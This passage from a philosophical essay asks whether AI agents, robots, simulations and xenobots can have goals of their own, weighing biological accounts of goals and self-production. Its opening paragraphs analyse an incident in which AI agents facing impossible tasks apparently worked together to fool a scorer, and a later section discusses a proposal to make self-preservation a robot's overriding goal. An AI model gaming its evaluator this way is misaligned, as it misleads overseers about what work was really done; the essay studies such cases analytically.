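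On the functional view, the incident is strong evidence of goals. The agents kept trying when the intended route was closed, changed their methods, and took steps that could help only later, which is the sensitivity to later effects that Butlin considers important. Dung says that a highly autonomous system can develop goals that its designer didn't intentionally give it. The aim of fooling the scorer fits that description, because although someone had to start the agents, nobody started them for that purpose.

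Barandiaran and Almendros could accept this description and still ask whose goal it was. No agent's continued existence depended on passing, and an agent that risked failure for the group wasn't protecting itself. A honeybee that dies defending its colony isn't protecting itself either, but the colony may perish without defenders, whereas this group of agents didn't maintain itself in any comparable way. Barandiaran and Almendros could also say the agents learned their language of sacrifice from human writing, but that wouldn't explain the risks the agents took as well as it explains their words.

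For Abel and colleagues, the answer depends on the frame. Risking failure looks like a mistake if we treat each agent as a separate individual whose goal is to pass its own test, but it looks like a sensible way to learn about the scorer if we treat the group as the individual. The second description predicts more of what happened, which is a reason to prefer it. We could also keep the agents separate and say that some had adopted the group's success as a goal.

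The incident is also relevant to co-constitution, because the agents that turned to cheating were usually those with impossible tasks. The lack of an affordance seems to have changed what they pursued, which is the step in Jaeger and colleagues' cycle with the least evidence in organisms. But whether the agents' goals changed depends on how we count goals, just as it does for a bacterium. The agents changed only their means if their goal was always to pass, but the impossible tasks led them to change goals if solving the problem and fooling the scorer count as separate ones.

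An experimenter could find out which description is better by adapting a test that psychologists use on animals. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes that food unpleasant. If the rat presses less at its next opportunity, before it can learn that pressing now brings something unpleasant, it was pressing to get the food. Similarly, an experimenter could tell agents in a safe simulation that nobody will use the score. If they stopped trying to fool the scorer but kept working on solvable problems, the score would have been only a means to something else.

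### Evolution and training

Evolution shaped what a bacterium pursues, and training shaped what an AI agent pursues. Neither chose its goals, so it isn't obvious why the bacterium's goals should be its own while the AI agent's belong to someone else.

In *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015) use this parallel to argue that if things could come to matter to organisms through evolution, they could come to matter to software too. Simple organisms, they say, follow rules as strictly as programs do, except that the rules are physical forces rather than instructions. They also wrote a program that starts with no information about its goals, abilities or surroundings. By observing its own actions, such as moving blocks, it infers which end state they seem to aim at, what each action requires and what each contributes to that end.

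Botelho and colleagues' account is close to the co-constitution thesis because it defines what something means to a system by its relation to the system's goals and capabilities, given its environment. But they acknowledge that a system may represent itself as having goals that don't control its behaviour. An observer could work out a thermostat's set temperature by watching it, and building a component into the thermostat that did the same wouldn't make reaching that temperature any more the thermostat's own goal.

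An animal can have goals of its own even when people chose the traits it was bred for. For centuries farmers bred from the dogs that herded best, yet a sheepdog circling a flock is pursuing its own goal, and often tries to herd ducks or children when nobody wants it to. This counts against one proposed difference between AI agents and organisms, which is that engineers choose what training rewards, whereas nobody chose what natural selection would favour.

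Evolution doesn't reliably favour what is good for the individual, as spawning salmon show. This weakens another argument for a difference, that evolution favours what is good for the organism while a reward needn't have anything to do with what is good for a program. Evolution also works through cues that can mislead, as when insects lay their eggs on car bonnets. Agents that pursue a score on an impossible task are in much the same position as those insects if OpenAI's training rewarded passing scores however the agents had obtained them, but whether it did is an open question. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to find out whether the misbehaviour goes back to particular training runs.

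On the selected-effects account, training may give a machine goals in nearly the same way evolution gives them to organisms. The main difference is that evolution works through reproduction, whereas training usually adjusts a single system. But animals also acquire goals by learning within a lifetime, and those goals don't come directly from reproduction either.

A better candidate for the difference between AI agents and animals is what determines which things are rewarding. An experimenter can decide what a rat must do to get sugar, but whether sugar is rewarding depends on the rat's body, which needs the energy. In a program, the engineer decides both what earns a reward and what counts as one. Reward doesn't match need perfectly even in rats, which will also work for saccharin, a sweetener that doesn't nourish them. But saccharin is rewarding only because it tastes like foods that usually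 nourish them.

If this is the important difference, it concerns self-maintenance rather than evolution. Jaeger's argument also separates the two. He says that natural selection adapts an organism's behaviour to its surroundings, but that the organism's primary goal comes from the fact that it makes itself. So a bacterium assembled from scratch in a laboratory, with no ancestors, would have that goal too.

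A language model's success helps it survive only in the sense that developers keep running the models that perform well and retire the others. People keep good hammers and throw away bad ones in the same way. A hammer's usefulness explains why it is still in the toolbox, but the hammer does nothing to repair or replace itself, and neither does a model that stays in service because its customers like it.

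## What would an artificial system need in order to have goals of its own?

On the organisational account, today's AI agents have no goals of their own because they do nothing to keep themselves in existence. The same account implies that an artificial system could have such goals if somebody built it differently. Taken together, the biological theories suggest four requirements:

- It makes and repairs its own parts (self-production).
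- It would cease to exist if its own activity didn't keep it going (precariousness).
- It adjusts its exchanges with its surroundings before conditions become fatal (regulation).
- It can acquire new actions and new aims (open-endedness).

Regulation is the strongest candidate for a necessary condition. A system that does the same thing whatever happens can't change how it reaches an end, so it has no plasticity. But on the organisational account regulation isn't sufficient, because a thermostat regulates temperature without having goals of its own.

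The case for precariousness is that it gives a system something to lose. In the Brain Inspired interview *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), Jaeger says that nothing is good or bad for a thing that doesn't have to work to stay in existence. Creatures may need to be precarious to acquire goals, but it is less clear that they need to be precarious to have them. Suppose a mouse became indestructible overnight and no longer needed food. It would presumably still smell cheese and find a way round whatever blocked its path. On the ecological account, it would still have the goal of reaching the cheese, while Jaeger would have to say that it had only kept the habit.

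Self-production is supposed to explain why the standard of success belongs to the system. A car, like an organism, stops working without fuel and maintenance, but its owner supplies both. Self-production can't require a system to make everything it needs, because no organism does. People, for instance, can't make vitamin C and have to get it from food.

An artificial system probably does not need open-endedness, the ability to acquire new actions and aims, to have goals of its own. A bacterium acquires hardly any in its lifetime, so if it has goals, a machine could have them without this ability too. López-Díaz and Gershenson treat open-endedness as a further achievement that some agents lack. Jaeger counts setting and adjusting one's own goals among the marks of general intelligence, which is a higher standard than having a goal.

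### Agents with something like hunger

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer decides what earns a reward. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) instead defines reward by an animal's internal state. Each internal variable, such as blood sugar, has a set point. The animal's "drive" increases as these variables move further from their set points, and an outcome's reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive.

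Suppose the set point for sugar is 10, each meal adds 2, and the drive is the square of the distance from the set point.

| Sugar before the meal | Sugar after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 8 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 12 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same meal is very good for a hungry agent and bad for a full one. Gibson would say the food affords eating in all three rows, but the value of eating it depends on the agent's needs.

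Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent which seeks as much of this reward as possible is thereby keeping itself stable. The reason is fairly simple. Let D₀ be the drive now, D₁ the drive one step later, and so on, and let each step of delay multiply a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. The rewards are D₀ − D₁, then D₁ − D₂, and so on, so their total value is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

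The agent can't change D₀, so it gets the most reward by keeping all the later drives small. If later rewards counted as much as earlier ones, γ would be 1 and the second term would vanish. The total reward would then depend only on where the agent started and finished, and starving for a long time in between would not reduce it.

Researchers have since trained simulated agents in this way. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), an agent moves around a square space and has to consume whichever resources it is short of. If it does nothing, its internal state drifts from the set points. It can take some actions only when it has enough energy. In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) compared several ways of turning the drive into a reward. Rewarding the change in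 the drive worked best, and adaptive behaviour emerged even though the agent controlled its body only through low-level motor commands.

*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) adds vulnerability, which is closer to precariousness. An agent is vulnerable if being in a bad state makes it harder for the agent to get out of that state. For example, an agent that is low on energy might move more slowly and so take longer to reach food.

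These agents regulate themselves, but they don't produce any of their own parts. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) says that internal variables of this kind influence an agent in ways that can't be reduced to externally defined objectives. This seems doubtful, because an engineer who programs an agent to keep a number between 5 and 15 has defined an objective from outside, even if the number describes the agent's internal state.

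The basic scheme also leaves out half of the co-constitution thesis. The value of the agent's surroundings depends on its set points, but nothing in those surroundings can change a set point. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests how the framework might extend to human motives beyond bodily needs. An agent that acquired new set points through experience would come closer to the thesis, although ordinary learning could explain how it acquired them.

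### Robots that can be hurt

A robot's internal variables can measure its physical condition rather than being numbers a programmer made up. *Interoceptive machine framework* gives stored energy, heat and strain on the moving parts as examples, and a real robot that ignores these will stop working.

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio observe that engineers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They propose that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as a goal of its own, above its other goals. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, a robot with this goal would sense threats to its existence and develop an artificial equivalent of feelings to guide it. Soft materials suit this purpose because they can tear,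 and sensors throughout the robot's skin could detect the tear.

Goals in the biological sense don't require feelings, but they might require a vulnerable body. A robot with a flat battery isn't very precarious, because it works again as soon as somebody charges it, whereas adding sugar doesn't revive a bacterium that has starved to death. A robot that accumulated damage would be more like the bacterium.

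The robot would still lack self-production. If it notices a tear and drives to a workshop, it has regulated its behaviour to protect itself, but a technician makes the new skin. This is true even if we count the technician as part of the robot's surroundings, like the plants an animal eats, because the animal turns the plants into its own skin, while the robot can't make skin from a sheet of silicone.

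### Two animats that behave alike

Walsh identifies goals by behaviour. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes a simulation that tests whether two systems that behave equally well could differ in an important way.

The animats are simulated creatures at the bottom of a grid 16 squares wide and 36 high. Blocks fall one at a time, drifting sideways, and an animat can move one square left or right at each step. It scores by catching blocks one square wide and avoiding blocks three squares wide. Its brain has two sensors, two motors and up to four other elements, each either on or off. The experimenters started fifty separate populations with no connections between these elements, then let them evolve for 60,000 generations through mutation and selection for higher scores.

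Thirteen of the fifty populations produced animats with perfect scores. In six of these, the brain contained loops, so some elements affected each other. In the other seven, signals passed in one direction only, from sensors to motors.

Anyone watching would say that all the animats were trying to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. Albantakis argues that this describes the rule the experimenters imposed, and needn't correspond to anything in the animat. To find out whether the animat contains a unified system, she uses integrated information, or Φ. Roughly, Φ measures how much the parts of a system together constrain its past and future states, beyond what they would if we cut the system in two at its weakest point.

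Φ is zero for a brain without loops, because its first elements affect later ones but nothing inside the brain affects those first elements. Such a brain is a series of switches, and any boundary around it is one we impose. In one of the brains with loops, two elements constrain each other and so form a unit with its own boundary, which excludes the sensors and motors.

This is a possible answer to Abel and colleagues, who hold that an observer has to choose where an agent's boundary lies, because here the boundary follows from which elements affect which. But the standard is very low, since two switches that copy each other would also form a unit. Φ comes from a controversial theory of consciousness, and someone who rejects that theory has less reason to think a boundary defined this way matters.

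Albantakis doesn't claim that the integrated animats have goals of their own, and they don't meet the other requirements. An animat makes none of its own elements, and catching the wrong blocks makes its design less likely to be copied but doesn't make it fall apart. When the task required more memory, the animats evolved more integrated brains, probably because brains with loops need fewer elements to do the same work. But a large enough brain without loops could in theory do any task, so good performance doesn't by itself show that a system is integrated.

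### Beads that keep their current

In 2015 Dilip Kondepudi, Bruce Kay and James Dixon described a structure with almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They put metal beads in a shallow dish of oil and applied a high voltage. The beads formed branching trees, which conducted current and moved like worms. Over time, the trees changed in ways that let more current flow through them. They moved towards positions where they received more energy and avoided conditions that reduced their supply.

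This looks like foraging, and in one respect the tree is more lifelike than a homeostatic agent. It falls apart without the current, which its own movements help to keep flowing, so it is precarious in a way that a number in a computer's memory isn't.

But the tree doesn't make the beads, and they survive when it comes apart. It also has no mechanism that regulates its movement. The electrical forces that hold the tree together also push it towards more current, much as gravity holds a river in its bed and pulls it to the sea. A bacterium has a separate mechanism, receptors that respond to sugar before the cell runs short, and these can also lead it towards something useless. López-Díaz and Gershenson consider this kind of anticipation necessary for agency. In their view, ordered structures that depend on a flow of energy, as the tree does, neither produce themselves nor have goals of their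 own.

López-Díaz and Gershenson also describe a non-living system that comes closer to self-production. In 2025, researchers used light to make polymers assemble into tiny hollow compartments, which grew and gave rise to more compartments. The population persisted and showed some heritable variation. López-Díaz and Gershenson still don't regard the compartments as agents, because nothing inside them is known to connect a signal about their surroundings with a response that would help them survive. The compartments therefore show that a system can reproduce without regulating what it does.

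### Machines built from living cells

Xenobots, which researchers make from the embryonic cells of the frog *Xenopus laevis*, are less than a millimetre across. For the first ones, reported in 2020, a computer program tested many arrangements of simulated skin and heart-muscle cells and kept those that moved best. Researchers then built these designs by hand. Later xenobots assembled themselves from skin cells and swam using cilia, which move fluid across the surface of a tadpole's skin. Xenobots can close deep cuts within minutes, and they live for a week or more on the yolk stored in their cells.

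In another experiment, published in 2021, xenobots moved around a dish of loose frog cells and pushed some of them into piles. Large enough piles developed into new xenobots. This replication usually stopped after a generation or two, but with a C-shaped design, also found by computer, it continued for four.

A xenobot's cells produce their own parts, regulate themselves and can die, so each cell meets the first three requirements. It is less clear that the xenobot as a whole does. It has no mouth or gut, so it can't replace its yolk by eating, and it needs people to supply loose cells before it can reproduce. More importantly, these experiments don't show that a xenobot moves in order to get anywhere. It may push cells into piles the way a cow crushes beetles, without having that as a goal. A researcher could test this by putting an obstacle between a xenobot and something it needs, and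 seeing whether it goes round.

López-Díaz and Gershenson regard xenobots as a test of their theory rather than as evidence for it. They leave open which parts of a xenobot's organisation engineers supplied, which parts the cells produce, and whether the group can restore the link between sensing and acting after damage.

If xenobots have goals, selected-effects theorists will find these hard to explain, since there were no earlier xenobots for selection to favour. But xenobots can't show that people can build a goal-directed system from non-living parts, because engineers made them by rearranging living cells.

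### Is a simulated need a need?

There is good reason to say that a simulated agent does not need energy. When its energy falls to zero, the program records a failure and usually restarts, and the computer is undamaged.

One reply is that goals depend on how a system is organised, whatever it is made of. In 1988, the computer scientist Hans Moravec imagined replacing a person's neurons one at a time with devices that do exactly the same job. The philosopher David Chalmers later developed a similar argument. There seems to be no point at which the person's mind would disappear, which suggests that a mind doesn't depend on biological material. If so, the person should keep her goals too.

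In *The Cyborg Myth*, an essay based on a talk he gave in February 2026, Jaeger objects that nobody can list everything a neuron does. Neurons send electrical signals, but they also respond to hormones, interact with other kinds of cell and maintain themselves. We could therefore never be sure that a device was equivalent to the neuron it replaced. He adds that each replacement takes time, and that nobody has shown that the mind would survive the interruption.

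These objections show only that we might not know whether the replacement had succeeded, and the thought experiment supposes that it does. Jaeger's point about maintenance is more damaging. He remarks in the interview that a brain made of today's devices would need outside repair, because the devices can't maintain themselves as cells do. Replacing the neurons would then change how the brain is organised as well as what it is made of, so even someone who thinks only organisation matters should accept that the difference could matter.

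The same applies to a simulated bacterium, because none of its simulated parts builds or repairs the circuits that carry out its reactions. The claim that organisation matters, not material, implies only that something made of other materials could have the bacterium's organisation if its parts really produced one another. It doesn't imply that the simulation has that organisation.

A simulated bacterium's relation to its computer is more like a virus's relation to the cell it infects than a real bacterium's relation to water. The computer carries out the simulated bacterium's reactions, and the infected cell's machinery makes the virus's parts. A defender of simulated needs might say that the computer is just the simulated bacterium's environment, as water is for a real one, but water doesn't carry out the real bacterium's reactions. López-Díaz and Gershenson don't count a virus on its own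 as self-producing, so by this comparison the simulated bacterium is at best a borderline case of self-production.

The dispute also depends on what a goal is. A simulated storm isn't wet, but a game of chess played on a computer is a real game of chess, because chess consists of moves, whatever carries them out. If a goal is a pattern of persistent and flexible behaviour, as Walsh holds, then goals are like chess, and a simulated agent that finds its way round obstacles to food really has one. If a goal has to come from a system's own self-maintenance, then goals are more like storms, and the simulated agent has only a representation of a need. A better simulation wouldn't settle the dispute, because the two sides could agree about everything that happens in it.

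### Could a machine make itself?

*The Cyborg Myth* concludes that present computers are unable "by design" to have selves or feelings. A computer keeps its software separate from its hardware so that it can run any program, and the program can't alter the processor that runs it. Jaeger argues that putting the computer in charge of the factory that makes its hardware doesn't help, because something has to make the factory's machines, something else has to make the machines that make those, and so on until somebody supplies a machine from outside.

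But the same series arises in a cell, and Jaeger himself explains that it ends there because the cell's parts make one another. An industrial system might end it in the same way. For example, a group of machines might mine ore, generate power, make computer chips and replace every worn-out machine in the group, including the ones that made the chips. Its programs would only have to direct the machines that built the next chips, not alter the chips they were running on. Software and hardware would remain separate in every computer, but the group as a whole would renew both.

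If self-production is what gives even a bacterium assembled in a laboratory its own goals, it shouldn't matter that people designed the group of machines and wrote its first programs, though Jaeger could object that it does. The main difficulty is practical, since a modern chip factory depends on a vast network of suppliers, and nobody has built anything like a closed group of machines.

Jaeger leaves open the possibility of artificial life. He accepts that living things could have a very different chemistry from ours, though he thinks today's metal and silicon technology is probably too rigid. In the interview, he agrees that somebody may eventually build a device with judgement of its own, but says it would need a radically different design and that nobody is close to producing one.

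In their preprint *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson therefore disagree with Jaeger less than it may seem. They describe their theory as "substrate-neutral but organizationally demanding". Like Jaeger, they hold that a language model by itself isn't an agent, because it doesn't maintain its hardware, its energy supply or the standards by which it succeeds, and that simulating a self-producing system isn't the same as making one.

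López-Díaz and Gershenson differ from Jaeger mainly about what computers could contribute. Jaeger says that putting algorithms into robots or connecting them in networks won't produce a living machine as long as software and hardware remain separate. López-Díaz and Gershenson think that a language model could be one component of a larger system that repaired its own sensors and machinery and maintained the conditions it needed to continue. The whole system would be the agent. The example of the self-renewing machines favours their view, because it suggests that a system can contain ordinary computers and still produce itself.

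They also propose measuring how far a system has got. One of their measures concerns "interpreters", the parts that connect a signal with a response, such as the proteins that connect a bacterium's sugar receptors to its flagella. An investigator gives each interpreter a weight for how much the system's survival depends on it, then works out

SCI = (total weight of the working interpreters that the system itself maintains) ÷ (total weight of all its interpreters)

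Suppose a robot has a battery gauge with weight 4, a heat sensor with weight 3, a camera with weight 2 and a bump sensor with weight 1, each wired to a suitable response. If the bump sensor is the only one it can make and fit itself, its score is 1/10. A bacterium that makes all its own interpreters scores 1. An investigator could check the score by damaging an interpreter and seeing whether the system restores it without outside help.

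The investigator still has to choose the weights and decide where the system ends. López-Díaz and Gershenson acknowledge that nobody has yet calibrated their measures on real systems and that no single score shows agency. But the test makes the disagreement with Jaeger partly empirical, because engineers could try to raise a robot's score one part at a time and see whether they met an obstacle that no redesign could remove.

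Even a robot that scored 1 might not adopt the goals its makers had for it. Suppose it made and repaired all its parts, and its makers used it to deliver parcels. Staying in repair would be a goal of its own, but delivering parcels would not help it do that. If the makers gave it raw materials in return for each delivery, a parcel would become an opportunity for the robot, but only as a means of staying in repair.
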